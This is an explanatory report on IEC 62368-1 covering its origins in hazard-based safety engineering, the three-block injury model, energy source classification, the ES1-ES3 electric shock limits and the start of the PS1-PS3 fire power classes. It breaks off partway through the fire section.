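# Hazard-based safety engineering and the energy source classes of IEC 62368-1

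## Where the standard came from and how it models injury

IEC 62368-1 is the international safety standard for audio, video, computing and communication equipment. It covers products such as televisions, laptops, printers and phone chargers, and is meant to reduce the risk that they injure people or catch fire. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 2010 and the fourth in 2023. The standard's underlying method is hazard-based safety engineering (HBSE), in which designers first identify the energy in a product that could cause harm, then place safeguards between that energy and whatever it could harm.

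A product safety standard gives designers, and the laboratories that check their work, a set of limits (how hot a handle may get, for example), construction requirements and tests. A manufacturer designs to the standard and sends samples to a test house, and a certification body may then allow its mark on the product. The IEC does not certify anything, and its standards are formally recommendations, as the foreword to IEC TR 62368-2 explains. This report is the drafting committee's own commentary on IEC 62368-1, available in Britain as BSI's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025). The standard becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it.

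This report uses four electrical quantities. Voltage, in volts, is the push that drives electricity between two points, and current, in amperes, is the rate at which it flows. For a steady supply, voltage times current gives power, in watts, the rate at which a circuit delivers energy. Power times time gives energy, in joules. A laptop charger that supplies 3 amperes at 20 volts delivers 60 watts, or 3,600 joules in a minute. A high value of one does not imply a high value of the others. The spark from a doorknob on a dry day involves thousands of volts but very little energy. A 12-volt car battery will not normally push a dangerous current through dry skin, but it can make a spanner dropped across its terminals red hot.

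### Why one standard replaced two

At the end of the twentieth century, IEC technical committee 74 (TC 74) wrote the safety standards for data processing equipment and office machines, and TC 92 wrote those for household audio and video equipment, according to an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design. The resulting standards were IEC 60950-1 for computing equipment and IEC 60065 for audio and video equipment.

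The division worked while computers stayed in offices and televisions in living rooms. Ecma International's *Safety of electronic equipment* (2002), a standard from a computer industry association, describes how it stopped working. Personal computers, once connected only to printers and the occasional modem, were now connected to amplifiers, video recorders and television sets. They had spread from the office to every room of the house, and the people using them or standing nearby were getting younger. The change in age matters for safety because a standard can't rely on children to be as sensible around equipment as adults at work.

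The IEC responded by merging the two committees into TC 108 and asking the new committee to write a single standard. But Nute (2012), in *Introduction to IEC 62368-1*, stresses that the new standard is not simply a merger of the old pair. According to the commentary that BSI reproduces, the "predominant reason" for the standard was to simplify the problems that arose when computing and consumer electronics came together. The standard uses a new theory of safety to do this, though other approaches were at least conceivable.

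### Rules from past incidents and rules from energy

Richard Nute, who helped to invent hazard-based safety engineering, describes the older safety standards as incident-based. They turned bad experiences into prohibitions and accumulated a list of past remedies and acceptable constructions. He contrasts them with hazard-based standards, which start from what the human body can tolerate. These identify the level at which each form of energy begins to injure, and set requirements for whatever keeps larger amounts away from people.

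If people burned their fingers on the rear grille of one kind of television, a rule of the older type might specify the size of the grille's slots. That rule would work for the television but not for a tablet computer, which has no grille. A rule of the newer type would state how hot a surface may become before it burns skin, and that limit would apply to the grille, the tablet and products not yet designed.

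Ecma International's *Safety of Electronic Equipment*, an undated slide deck from the committee behind the 2002 standard, describes practical problems with the older standards. Because they described designs, they had to be revised with each advance in technology. They also differed widely from one another, lacked requirements for some product families and were hard to use because of their cross-references.

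These accounts come from advocates, and the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. IEC 60950-1 already limited energy at its source through "safety extra-low voltage", a circuit held to a voltage too low to injure. The new standard still offers proven constructions for some applications, as an alternative to meeting the performance requirement by test. Hazard-based rules also draw on experience. Ecma's committee reviewed field experience alongside risk analysis when it set its criteria, then checked its hypotheses in the laboratory. The main change is that an incident now helps to locate a threshold or test a safeguard, where before it might have led to a ban on one construction.

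### From Hewlett-Packard to the IEC

HBSE began as a training course at Hewlett-Packard. Nute, a product safety engineer there for 19 years, co-developed it. The course belonged to Hewlett-Packard and to Agilent, the instruments company that Hewlett-Packard spun off in 1999. UL, the American testing and certification company formerly known as Underwriters Laboratories, later taught it under licence.

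Ecma International turned the idea from classroom teaching into a standard, ECMA-287, and dates the first edition to June 1999. For the second edition, of December 2002, its technical committee brought in test houses and members of European and Japanese industry associations, and presented the document's structure at meetings in Japan, the United States and Europe. Much of the later IEC standard is already recognisable in the text, which covers equipment rated at no more than 600 volts, distinguishes three kinds of person by their training, and sorts electrical sources into ES 1, ES 2 and ES 3.

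ECMA-287's requirements apply only where safety is involved. To find out whether it is, Ecma International advises in a note that engineers investigate carefully, using fault tree analysis, failure modes and effects analysis, or something similar. Fault tree analysis starts from a harmful event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts one by one and trace the consequences of each way a part can fail. Engineers using the earliest published standard of this kind were therefore still advised to analyze failures as well as energy sources.

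Ecma gave the final draft of the second edition to a TC 108 working group called the Hazard Based Standard Development Team, whose chief technical officer was Nute. It also passed on a list of issues that its own committee had failed to agree on or had run out of time to resolve. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IEC TC 108 Safety of electronic equipment within the field of audio/video* reproduces the team's mandate. The team was to address specific hazards, stay independent of any particular technology, and state the principle behind each requirement. It was also to rely on engineering principles, research and field experience, and to express compliance in terms of performance as far as possible. The team still maintains the standard.

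### What the committee meant to keep

The committee's own commentary describes a more modest change than the promotional slides might suggest. Introducing the standard is "not intended to result in significant changes to the existing safety philosophy", meaning the philosophy that produced IEC 60065 and IEC 60950-1. The commentary does describe HBSE as a novel way of developing safety requirements that takes learning and experience to apply.

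There is good evidence that the committee meant this. Nute reports that the limits separating hazardous from harmless energy come from existing IEC publications, the basic and group safety documents that many product committees share. The lowest electrical class, ES1, took over the role of two older categories, safety extra-low voltage and the limited current circuit. UL Solutions' *Preparing for IEC 62368-1 4th Edition* explains that until the fourth edition, a manufacturer could build a power supply certified under the old standards into a new product without further evaluation. The committee would hardly have allowed this if it had thought the old rules unsafe.

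The novelty is therefore mostly in how the requirements are derived and arranged. The committee was aiming at roughly the same level of protection as the old standards, using a more general method, so the replacement of those standards is not proof that HBSE makes products safer.

### Editions and transition dates

TC 108 recommended waiting at least five years after the first edition was published in 2010 before it took effect. Nute warned in 2012 that nobody could guarantee regulators would keep to that timing, and in Europe the change took twice as long. The second edition, published in 2014, improved the technical treatment and usability and became the basis of the European changeover. According to CSA Group, a Canadian certification body, the European version's date of withdrawal, by which national bodies had to withdraw conflicting older standards, was 20 December 2020. North American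 certifiers worked to the same date for new certifications.

The third edition (2018) covered newer technology such as wireless charging, insulating liquids and outdoor equipment. CSA Group lists 6 July 2024 as that edition's enforcement date in the United States and Canada. The IEC published the fourth edition on 26 May 2023, with revised requirements for openings in fire enclosures, liquid-filled components and battery charging, and a new table for external circuits. The joint American and Canadian version came out on 31 July 2025. Australia published its new version in March 2026 and, according to CAICT's *Australia* (2026), will keep the previous one in force until March 2029.

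In Europe, the edition that standards bodies treat as current may differ for some time from the one that carries legal weight. The European text of the fourth edition, which ÚNMS SR's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2024) reproduces for Slovakia, sets 15 February 2027 as the date for withdrawing conflicting national standards. But a European standard's main legal benefit, that conforming products are presumed to meet the law, applies only once the European Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal. In October 2025 three consultants who assess standards for that purpose returned about 500 comments on the fourth edition, some of them calling for substantial restructuring, and the responsible European committee gave up on the assessment. *Update on EN IEC 62368-1:2024 + A11:2024 and OJEU Harmonization Status* (2025), from the Slovenian test house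 SIQ, judged listing "highly unlikely" and advised manufacturers to plan on continuing to use the older listed version.

The visible work on the standard's text is an amendment. DIN's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment*, a German project entry that starts on 11 July 2025, describes Amendment 1 as correcting technical errors in the fourth edition. BSI's *Draft BS EN IEC 62368-1/AMD1 Amendment 1* (2025) appeared three days later. The Bureau of Indian Standards' list of TC 108 projects, compiled with dates from 2024, does not include a fifth edition, but that list is now old. The IEC has undertaken to leave the fourth edition unchanged only until 2026, so a decision to start a fifth could come soon. The amendment suggests that the committee is correcting the fourth edition first.

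### The three-block model

All the editions are based on one diagram. Chen (2010), in *HBSE’s Three Block Models*, a technical brief from UL's Taiwan office, presents injury as three blocks in a row: an energy source capable of causing harm, a transfer of that energy, and a body part that receives it. If any one of them is missing, there is no injury. Nute adds that the energy reaching the body must be large enough and last long enough to cause injury.

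In a laptop's power adapter, for example, the source is the components that turn some of the electrical power into heat. The heat passes by conduction through the plastic case to the skin of a bare leg resting against it. Someone who brushes past the adapter feels warmth, but someone who falls asleep against it may be burned at the same case temperature because the contact lasts longer.

The designer can intervene at the source or in the transfer of energy to the body. A more efficient circuit gives off less heat, perhaps too little to burn anyone, and an air gap or a thicker case can slow the heat's transfer. Anything put there for that purpose is a safeguard, and the diagram for safety shows it in place of the injury diagram's transfer block. The designer can't control the body part, but Nute points out on one slide that "Body susceptibility does not vary with products!" If skin burns at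 the same temperature and duration whatever the hot object is, a threshold found once will apply to every product.

The working procedure follows from the diagram:

1. Identify an energy source in the product.
2. Compare it with the threshold for injury. If it falls below, no safeguard is necessary.
3. If it exceeds the threshold, identify the ways in which the energy could reach a body part.
4. Design a safeguard that prevents the transfer.
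5. Measure whether the safeguard works, and improve it or add another if it does not.

The standard refines the second step by using three classes of energy in place of a single line between safe and hazardous.

Chen and Nute both write that no injury occurs once a suitable safeguard is in place, but the standard's prescribed safeguards are meant only to reduce the likelihood of pain, injury and fire damage, since insulation can crack and covers can come off. The standard also assumes that nobody will deliberately create the conditions for an injury, so its model doesn't cover a person determined to defeat the safeguards.

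Chen uses the same three blocks for fire. The source is electrical energy that turns into heat, the transfer carries that heat to a fuel, and the fuel, usually a material in the product itself, replaces the body part. For example, if a pin in an old amplifier's power socket is loose, current heats the poor contact, and the heat spreads into the plastic holding the pin until the plastic ignites. A designer can limit the power available at the contact or put thermal resistance between the contact and the plastic.

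A burning fuel, however, releases energy of its own. The electrical source only has to supply enough energy to start the fire, which can then do far more damage than that energy could alone. Chen therefore includes a safeguard with no exact counterpart in the adapter example, the fire enclosure, which contains a fire after ignition.

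## What an energy source is and how it gets its class

An energy source is a part or circuit that can deliver energy to a person or to combustible material. It is the first block of the three-block model, and the safeguards a designer must provide depend on it. The standard does not formally define the term. The third edition defines more than a hundred other terms but explains energy sources only in its introduction.

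According to that introduction, a source hurts someone by transferring energy "to or from a body part". The words "or from" cover cases such as a sharp metal corner, which counts as a source of mechanical energy even though it holds no energy of its own. The motion of a hand that catches on it causes the cut.

Products draw electrical energy from the mains, a separate power supply or a battery, and turn some of it into other forms. The conversion may be the purpose of the product, as with the sound from a loudspeaker, or a by-product, as with the heat from a circuit board. Most equipment contains several types of source, as Kinno (2010) points out in *General Energy Source Classifications*, a brief from UL's Japanese office. One connection can also have different classes for different harms, so a class means little unless the harm is named. In a combined printer and fax machine that Nute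 takes apart, the telephone circuit is class 2 for electric shock and class 3 for fire.

### How a source differs from a hazard, a risk and a failure

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Robinson, 2023, *Electronic equipment product safety introduction*).

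The terminals of a small torch battery are an energy source but not a shock hazard, because the voltage is too low to hurt anyone. The mains conductors inside a sealed power adapter are a hazard, but the risk is small as long as nobody can reach them. A second layer of plastic would reduce the risk further, but the conductors would remain class 3, because the class describes what the energy could do if it reached a person's body.

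A failure is an event, such as a component short-circuiting or insulation cracking. It can raise the level of an energy source or remove a safeguard against it. Mains conductors are dangerous even when nothing has failed, and many failures hurt nobody. For example, a remote control with a broken circuit usually just stops working.

### The three classes

The standard sorts sources of every form into three classes, with one description for the body and another for materials that can burn.

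| Class | Effect on the body | Effect on combustible material |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Can perhaps be felt, but does not hurt | Ignition is unlikely |
| Class 2 | Hurts, but does not injure | Ignition is possible, but the fire grows and spreads only to a limited extent |
| Class 3 | Injures | Ignition is likely, and the fire grows and spreads quickly |

The classes in the body column depend on how bad the effect is, while those in the fire column also depend on how likely a fire is to start. A fire class is therefore closer to a statement of risk than a shock class is.

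Engineers who explain the table tend to use milder wording. Kinno writes that class 2 energy may cause pain but is unlikely to injure, and that class 3 energy is capable of injuring. Robinson writes that "Injury is likely" for class 3. Kinno's "capable of" seems the better reading, because class 3 begins immediately above the class 2 limit, and a source just over that limit will leave many people unharmed.

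### Why the lines fall at pain and injury

The two lines match what the standard allows to reach an ordinary person, meaning anyone without relevant training. While the product is working, even if someone misuses it in a predictable way, that person should not be exposed to energy that can cause pain. If one thing in the product has failed, the person may be exposed to energy that can cause pain but not injury. A designer therefore needs to know which side of each line a source falls on, and no round number of volts or watts would show this for every form of energy.

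Susceptibility to injury does vary between people, however. The standard's introduction notes that the threshold for some sources depends on body mass, so a lighter person is hurt by less energy. It also mentions age, health, emotional state, drugs and skin, and adds that people who look alike can still differ. This is consistent with Nute's point that susceptibility does not vary with products. But it means that the committee chose each limit from a range of human responses, so class 2 can mean only that a source is "unlikely to injure".

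The introduction also ties the classes to the body's response only for electrical and thermal energy. For combustible material, moving parts and radiation, it says the limits are "based on experience and basic safety standards". Pain is a poor marker for some of these harms anyway. X-rays can injure without hurting at the time, and according to the introduction, some injuries appear only months or years after exposure.

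### Magnitude and duration

Within each form of energy, a source's class depends on the measurable quantity that best predicts the response, and often on how long that quantity lasts. The quantities are voltage and current for shock, mainly power for fire, and surface temperature for burns. In Robinson's simplified table of touch temperatures, a metal part is class 1 up to 48 °C if someone holds it for more than a minute, and up to 70 °C if someone touches it for less than a second.

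The class of an energy source rarely depends on how many joules it holds. Ranking capacitors, which store electric charge, by joules would put some of them in the wrong order for shock. The class 1 limit for a capacitor of 300 nanofarads or more is 60 volts, so a one-farad capacitor at 60 volts is class 1, although it holds 1,800 joules (half the capacitance times the voltage squared). A 0.8-nanofarad capacitor charged to just over 10,000 volts holds only about 0.04 joules but is class 3.

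The class 2 limits for capacitors follow charge more closely than energy. From 1,000 to 60,000 volts, every row of the table permits a charge (capacitance times voltage) of about 8 millionths of a coulomb, while the permitted energy rises sixtyfold, from about 0.004 to 0.24 joules.

Elsewhere, the standard uses joules to measure how hard the tester strikes a safeguard, for example in the impact test for a battery cover.

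### Normal, abnormal and single fault conditions

The standard classifies an energy source by its behaviour under normal operating conditions, abnormal operating conditions and single fault conditions. A circuit that is harmless in normal use may become harmful if a blanket covers the product or a component fails.

A **normal operating condition** represents the range of use one can reasonably expect. Testers generally use the harshest end of that range. For example, a laptop might run a demanding program while charging an empty battery.

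An **abnormal operating condition** is a temporary state that is neither normal use nor a fault in the equipment itself. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but follows from predictable human behaviour. Typical examples are covered ventilation openings and a battery put in backwards.

A **single fault condition** is the failure of one component, device or safeguard while the equipment is otherwise operating normally. The definition excludes reinforced safeguards, which a designer may use alone in place of two safeguards.

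Ecma International's 2002 standard classed single faults as abnormal conditions, but the IEC standard separates the two. A class 1 source must stay within the class 1 limits in normal and abnormal operation. Under a single fault, it may exceed those limits but not the class 2 limits. If an abnormal condition causes a component to fail, as when a blocked vent overheats a part until it breaks, the more lenient single-fault rule applies.

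A source that exceeds the class 2 limits in any of the three conditions is class 3. The table below applies these general rules to four imaginary sources.

| Level in normal operation | Level in abnormal operation | Level under the worst single fault | Class of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
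| Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 3 | Class 3 |

The last source does not hurt anyone while the product is intact, but it is class 3 because one broken part could make it dangerous. The product therefore needs class 3 safeguards from the day it leaves the factory.

The first row depends on a slightly generous reading of the text. Read literally, the class 2 definition also covers a source that exceeds the class 1 limits only under a single fault. The class 1 definition has to take priority, because otherwise its allowance for faults would have no effect.

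The rule is stricter for electric shock. If an ordinary component fails, a class 1 circuit must stay within the class 1 limits. It may rise to class 2 levels only when the failure is in a basic or supplementary safeguard, such as insulation meant to protect people.

### Classification by declaration

A manufacturer does not always have to establish the true class. The standard lets it declare a class 1 source to be class 2 or class 3, and a class 2 source to be class 3. It can't declare a source to be in a lower class, even if it believes the source is harmless. The fourth edition still has a clause on classification by declaration.

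This helps a designer who doesn't know the true level. Suppose a company buys a power module and the supplier will not disclose how it behaves when its parts fail. To show that the output is class 1, the company would have to find the worst single fault and measure the output under it. Instead, it can declare the output class 3 and provide the safeguards for that class, which are sufficient whatever the true class is. If the output is really class 1 or 2, the company has spent money on more insulation or a stronger enclosure than it needed. Declaring the output class 2 without measuring it could leave users with too little protection, because the output might be class 3.

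The standard also fixes the class of some sources in advance. The mains neutral conductor is normally close to earth voltage, but it is class 3 for shock, presumably because a wiring fault can put the full mains voltage on it. According to Robinson's summary, an unclassified circuit is class 3 for fire by default.

Declaring a source to be class 3 has two practical limits. First, class 3 has no maximum. A 200-volt circuit and a 20,000-volt circuit can both be class 3, but insulation that withstands the first may fail immediately against the second. The class determines how many safeguards a person needs, but the designer still has to know roughly how high the voltage can go to make each one strong enough. Second, some parts have to be touched. A manufacturer gains nothing by declaring the metal shell of a headphone plug to be class 3, since it would then have to keep people from touching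 the shell.

### Two hard cases

Nute sets his audience a puzzle about a source that supplies 600 volts and 15 milliamperes at 35 kHz. At that frequency, the class 1 limits for shock are 44 volts and 17.5 milliamperes. The voltage is almost fourteen times its limit, but the current is below its limit.

Nute's answer is class 1, because an electrical source leaves that class only if it exceeds both the voltage and current limits. It reaches class 3 only if it exceeds both of the higher limits. Both must be exceeded because high voltage does little harm if the source can't push enough current through a body. The class depends on the most that the source can deliver, so a reading of 15 milliamperes taken below maximum output would not be enough to classify it.

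The standard qualifies his answer in two ways. First, the current must stay below 17.5 milliamperes in abnormal operation and when an ordinary component fails. If a single resistor limits the current and its failure would let through more than the class 2 limit, the source is class 3. Second, at frequencies this high, the class 1 current limit applies only if the area a person can touch is no more than one square centimetre.

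In the second case, a source's class depends on where someone touches it. A device might have two bare metal contacts, one at 40 volts above earth and the other at 40 volts below it, both supplying steady direct current. The class 1 voltage limit for direct current is 60 volts. A person standing on the ground who touches either contact is exposed to 40 volts, which is class 1, but touching both at once exposes them to 80 volts, which is class 2 if the source can also deliver more than the class 1 current limit.

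The standard deals with this by stating its electrical limits "with respect to earth or with respect to an accessible part". On the natural reading, the contacts have to meet the limits in both comparisons, so this pair is class 2 if a person can touch both at once. An electrical source is therefore strictly a pair of points between which a body could complete a circuit, rather than the single part that the definition at the start suggests. The designer has to check each pair within a person's reach.

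## Electric shock: classes ES1, ES2 and ES3

When a person's body completes a circuit, the current through it does the harm. Nerves and muscles work by small electrical signals, so an outside current can trigger them. A very small current produces a tingle, and a larger one makes muscles contract, perhaps causing only a startled jerk of the arm. As the current rises, it can keep the hand clenched around the conductor, and it can stop a person's breathing if it crosses the chest. The most dangerous effect is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping blood.

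In this range, the ES1 limit is roughly where a person starts to react, and the ES2 limit is roughly where some people can no longer let go.

### Dalziel's let-go experiments

Much of the evidence about letting go comes from Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California. According to *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), an Electronics World column written as a conversation, Dalziel and his colleague W. R. Lee exposed 134 male and 28 female volunteers to a gradually rising current to find the highest level at which each could still release a small wire.

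Slightly above that current, a person can no longer let go of the wire to end the shock. The damage from a shock depends on how long it lasts as well as on the current.

In *Reevaluation of Lethal Electric Currents*, Dalziel and Lee (1968) estimated that 99.5% of men can let go of a live conductor at currents up to 9 milliamperes (mA), and 99.5% of women at currents up to 6 mA. They warned that 20 to 40 mA across the chest may stop a person's breathing.

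The precision of the 99.5% figures is a little misleading. Half a percent of the 134 men or the 28 women tested is less than one person, so both figures must extrapolate beyond the weakest volunteers. The figure for women is also based on a small sample.

The volunteers were also adults, while the standard covers equipment that children use. The *Radiofrequency Radiation Dosimetry Handbook* reproduces a summary by Guy and Chou (1982) of the currents at which a shock is painful but people keep control of their muscles. The summary gives the same 9 mA for men and 6 mA for women, and 5 mA for children.

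### From zones of effect to classes

IEC 60479, the IEC's guide to the effects of current on people and livestock, plots current against duration and divides the chart into four zones. The values below are for current flowing between the hand and the feet. Other paths need a correction, because a different share of the current reaches the heart.

| Zone | Alternating current, 15 to 100 Hz | Direct current | Usual effects |
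|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.5 mA | Up to 2 mA | Perhaps a slight sensation, but usually no startle |
| 2 | From 0.5 mA to curve b | From 2 mA to curve b | Involuntary muscle contractions, but usually no harm |
| 3 | Above curve b | Above curve b | Strong contractions and reversible disturbances of the heart, but usually no organic damage |
| 4 | Above curve c | Above curve c | Possible cardiac arrest, breathing arrest and burns, with fibrillation more likely as current and duration rise |

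Curve b is the let-go threshold. It is a curve because people can withstand more current for a few hundredths of a second than for several seconds.

TC 108 used the top of zone 1 as the limit for ES1 and curve b as the limit for ES2. In the BSI commentary, the committee calls it "not acceptable to go to the limits of either Zone 3 or 4".

ES3 therefore begins at currents that usually cause no lasting damage, although class 3 is generally defined as energy that injures. The low limit makes sense because someone who can't let go stays in the circuit, and a longer shock is more dangerous. It also leaves some margin before fibrillation, the worst outcome. *Threshold and UL Limits for Continuous 60-Hz Current and Their Effects* (2007), a short reference table, gives a fibrillation threshold of 35 mA, seven times the ES2 limit for alternating current.

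### The steady-state limits

The UL brief *Electrical Energy Source (ES) vs. SELV and LCC* (Sato, 2010) gives the limits for sources that deliver a continuous voltage or current. Alternating values are r.m.s. (root mean square), meaning the steady voltage or current that would produce the same heating. The letter f stands for the frequency in kilohertz.

| Type of supply | ES1 limits | ES2 limits |
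|---|---|---|
| Direct current | 60 V or 2 mA | 120 V or 25 mA |
| Alternating, up to 1 kHz | 30 V or 0.5 mA | 50 V or 5 mA |
| Alternating, 1 to 100 kHz | 30 + 0.4f V or 0.5f mA | 50 + 0.9f V or 5 + 0.95f mA |
| Alternating, above 100 kHz | 70 V or 50 mA | 140 V or 100 mA |

These numbers come from the first edition but should still hold for the fourth. UL Solutions' *Certification Impact Analysis* (2023), which compares the fourth edition with the third, describes the revisions to this table as minor and "not intended to be technical changes". Most clarify wording or concern high-frequency voltages.

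The limits are higher for direct current because it stimulates muscles mainly when it starts, stops or changes quickly. Mains current reverses direction 100 or 120 times a second, so it keeps stimulating muscles.

Some circuits carry direct and alternating current at once. For these, Ecma International's 2002 standard required that the direct voltage divided by its limit, plus the alternating voltage divided by its limit, not exceed 1. With the ES1 limits above, a circuit with 30 volts of direct voltage could also have up to 15 volts of low-frequency alternating voltage.

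### Why the ES2 current limit fell from 10 to 5 mA

Ecma's 2002 standard set the ES2 limit for low-frequency alternating current at 10 mA, twice the 5 mA limit in the 2010 IEC standard. The limits probably differ because IEC 60479, the guide behind both, changed in between. The 2007 reference table gives the guide's let-go threshold as 10 mA, beside a UL limit of 5 mA. TC 108 took its ES2 limit from the let-go curve in the guide's 2005 edition.

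Dalziel's results show that the older value, 10 mA, was too high. It is above the 99.5% figure for men and well above the one for women. Guy and Chou's summary also gives a let-go threshold of 10.5 mA for women, apparently a typical value, so a large share of women might have been unable to release a conductor that the 2002 standard placed in ES2, even though ES2 energy is supposed to hurt without injuring.

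TC 108 tightened only some of Ecma's limits. It kept the ES2 limit of 25 mA for direct current and raised the ES2 voltage limit above 100 kHz from 120 to 140 volts. These choices are more consistent with a correction to the low-frequency let-go value than with a general move towards caution.

Even the lower limit, 5 mA, leaves little or no margin for children, because Guy and Chou give the same figure for them. Sato writes that ES2 can cause muscle tetanus in children, a sustained contraction that could stop them from letting go. The standard allows this partly because ES2 should reach an ordinary person only after a failure.

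### Why a source must exceed both limits

A source leaves a class only if it exceeds both the voltage limit and the current limit, which is why the table of limits uses the word "or". This rule decided Nute's 600-volt puzzle, in which the current was low, but a low voltage also keeps a source in its class. Sato points out that a metal surface at 60 volts d.c. or less is ES1 however much current the source behind it could supply. *ES1, LPS and SELV voltage and source requirements summary*, from IEEE 802, the committee that writes the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, gives the same two alternatives.

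The rule follows from Ohm's law, by which the current through a body equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance. The current stays small if either the source cannot supply more or the voltage is too low to drive much current through the body's resistance.

If a source can't supply more than 2 mA, nobody can receive more than that from it, whatever the state of their skin. Low voltage protects less reliably, because the body's resistance varies enormously. *Electric Shock*, a university physics page by Nave, compares two people who touch a 120-volt household supply. One has a resistance of 100,000 ohms and receives 1.2 mA. The other is sweaty and barefoot after playing tennis and may have a resistance of only 1,000 ohms, which lets through 120 mA.

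The same arithmetic can be applied to the ES1 limit of 30 volts for alternating current:

| Body resistance | Current at 30 volts | Where that current falls |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 ohms | 0.5 mA | At the ES1 limit |
| 10,000 ohms | 3 mA | Between the ES1 and ES2 limits |
| 1,000 ohms | 30 mA | Six times the ES2 limit |

The voltage limits therefore depend on an assumption about skin. Ecma derived its limits from IEC 61201, a guide to safe low voltages, using the values for dry conditions and a contact area no larger than a hand. Another part of the shock guide, IEC's *Effects of current on human beings and livestock* (2007), gives threshold voltages for startle, strong contraction and fibrillation to help committees make this conversion.

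Other rules change the voltage limit when the assumption fails. According to IEEE 802's summary, IEC 61140, a general standard on electric shock, allows 60 volts d.c. in dry locations without large areas of contact, but only 15 volts elsewhere. TC 108 dealt with part of the problem by limiting the scope of IEC 62368-1. The fourth edition excludes equipment for indoor wet areas until the committee has written requirements for it, according to UL Solutions.

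The either-or rule is reasonable for a dry office or living room, where it saves designers from adding insulation around circuits that can't hurt anyone. It would be a poor rule for a product that people use with wet hands.

### Frequency

Nerves respond less to a current that reverses direction very quickly, because each pulse in one direction is too short to trigger them. Between about 1 and 100 kHz, the smallest current a person can feel rises almost in proportion to the frequency. Above that range people feel only heat, so the danger shifts from muscle contraction to burns.

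The limits follow this pattern. The ES2 current limit rises from 5 mA at mains frequency to 100 mA above 100 kHz. Guy and Chou's summary includes values at 60 Hz and 10 kHz, which makes it possible to compare the limits with effects on people:

| | At 60 Hz | At 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Women begin to feel the current | 0.7 mA | 8 mA |
| ES1 limit | 0.5 mA | 5 mA |
| Children feel pain but keep muscle control | 5 mA | 27 mA |
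| ES2 limit | 5 mA | 14.5 mA |

The ES1 limit is somewhat below the point of sensation at both frequencies. The ES2 limit matches the children's value at 60 Hz but is about half of it at 10 kHz, so it is more conservative at the higher frequency.

### Charged capacitors and single pulses

A charged capacitor can deliver a large current, but only for a moment, so the standard sets a voltage limit for each capacitance instead of applying the steady-state limits. The contents list in BSI's 2025 edition of the commentary describes these values as the threshold of pain. In Ecma's 2002 table, a 91-nanofarad capacitor stays within ES2 up to 200 volts.

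Many products have a capacitor across the mains input to filter out electrical interference, and it can stay charged after someone unplugs the product. On a 230-volt supply, it may hold about 325 volts, the peak of the mains waveform. A 100-nanofarad capacitor at that voltage is ES3, and it is connected to the bare pins of the plug.

Designers usually add a resistor that drains the charge. UL Solutions reports that the third edition allowed two seconds for the charge to drain before someone could touch the pins. The fourth allows five seconds for equipment with industrial plugs, since most of it is in data centres, where people rarely touch a plug so soon.

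The resistor can also break, leaving the capacitor charged. The commentary therefore treats the two parts as a pair and requires the capacitor to stay within the ES2 limits even then. At 325 volts, this means a maximum capacitance between 28 and 41 nanofarads.

For a single pulse, the class depends on the peak voltage and the duration. Ecma's limits start at 10 milliseconds, and pulses of 1 to 10 milliseconds have to meet the 10-millisecond limit. Duration matters for the heart as well as the muscles, because a shock shorter than 200 milliseconds can start fibrillation only if it arrives during a vulnerable part of the heartbeat.

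### When several circuits connect to one device

Touch current is the current through a person who touches an accessible part and earth, or two accessible parts at once. Mains-powered equipment normally leaks a little current, for example through its interference filters. The current from one product may be harmless, but the currents from several products connected to the same device can add up.

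The commentary illustrates this with an office telephone exchange. Suppose an exchange has 20 lines and the equipment on each leaks 0.1 mA into it. While the exchange's earth wire is intact, the combined current flows harmlessly to earth. If the wire breaks, the current may instead flow through someone who touches the metal case.

Each line contributes only a fifth of the ES1 limit, but the total could reach 2 mA, four times the limit. This total assumes that the currents rise and fall together, which is the worst case. A designer who tested each line separately would miss the problem, so the designer has to consider the currents together.

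### A worked example

Many telephone and network products run on 48 volts d.c. In normal operation, such a supply is within ES1 even if it can deliver more than 25 mA, the ES2 current limit, because its voltage is below the ES1 limit of 60 volts, and below that limit the available current does not matter.

The worst single fault determines the supply's class. If a fault raises the output to 100 volts, the supply exceeds both ES1 limits but stays below the ES2 voltage limit of 120 volts. The supply remains ES1 if the failed part is a safeguard, such as protective insulation, but is ES2 if the failed part is an ordinary component. If the fault raises the output to 130 volts, the supply exceeds both ES2 limits and is ES3.

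The table below adds two more cases.

| Highest output under a single fault | If a basic or supplementary safeguard failed | If an ordinary component failed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 V, more than 25 mA | ES1 | ES1 |
| 100 V, more than 25 mA | ES1 | ES2 |
| 130 V, at most 20 mA | ES1 | ES2 |
| 130 V, more than 25 mA | ES3 | ES3 |

The either-or rule applies again in the third row. A current limit keeps the supply out of ES3 unless the same fault also disables that limit.

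The 100-volt case would have failed under the older standard for computing equipment. Sato's comparison shows that the older standard's safety extra-low voltage category had the same 60-volt limit in normal use, but after a fault the voltage could exceed that limit for no more than 0.2 seconds. ES1 has no such time limit, so a person could touch the 100-volt output for as long as the fault lasts. TC 108 aimed to keep roughly the old level of protection, but the new rule is more lenient on this point.

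## Fire: power classes PS1, PS2 and PS3 and ignition sources

Plastic ignites when it gets hot enough, which depends largely on how much power a circuit can turn into heat. The shock limits are a poor guide to fire because they describe what a human body can tolerate. For example, the 12-volt supply in a desktop computer may be able to deliver 20 amperes. Its voltage is too low to give anyone a harmful shock, so it is ES1, but a fault could turn up to 240 watts into heat inside a plastic connector, so it is also PS3, the highest of the standard's three power source (PS) classes.

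A source can also have a high electrical class and a low power class. For example, a 300-volt d.c. supply limited to 30 mA is ES3 because it exceeds both ES2 limits, but it is only PS1 because it can supply at most 9 watts.

### The limits and their time windows

Nezu and Sato (2011), in *Classification & Electrical Measurement of PS1, PS2 and PS3 Power Sources*, a UL brief on the first edition, give these limits:

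| Class | Power available from the source |
|---|---|
| PS1 | Up to 500 W for the first 3 seconds, then up to 15 W |
| PS2 | More than PS1, but no more than 100 W after 5 seconds |
| PS3 | More than PS2, or never classified |
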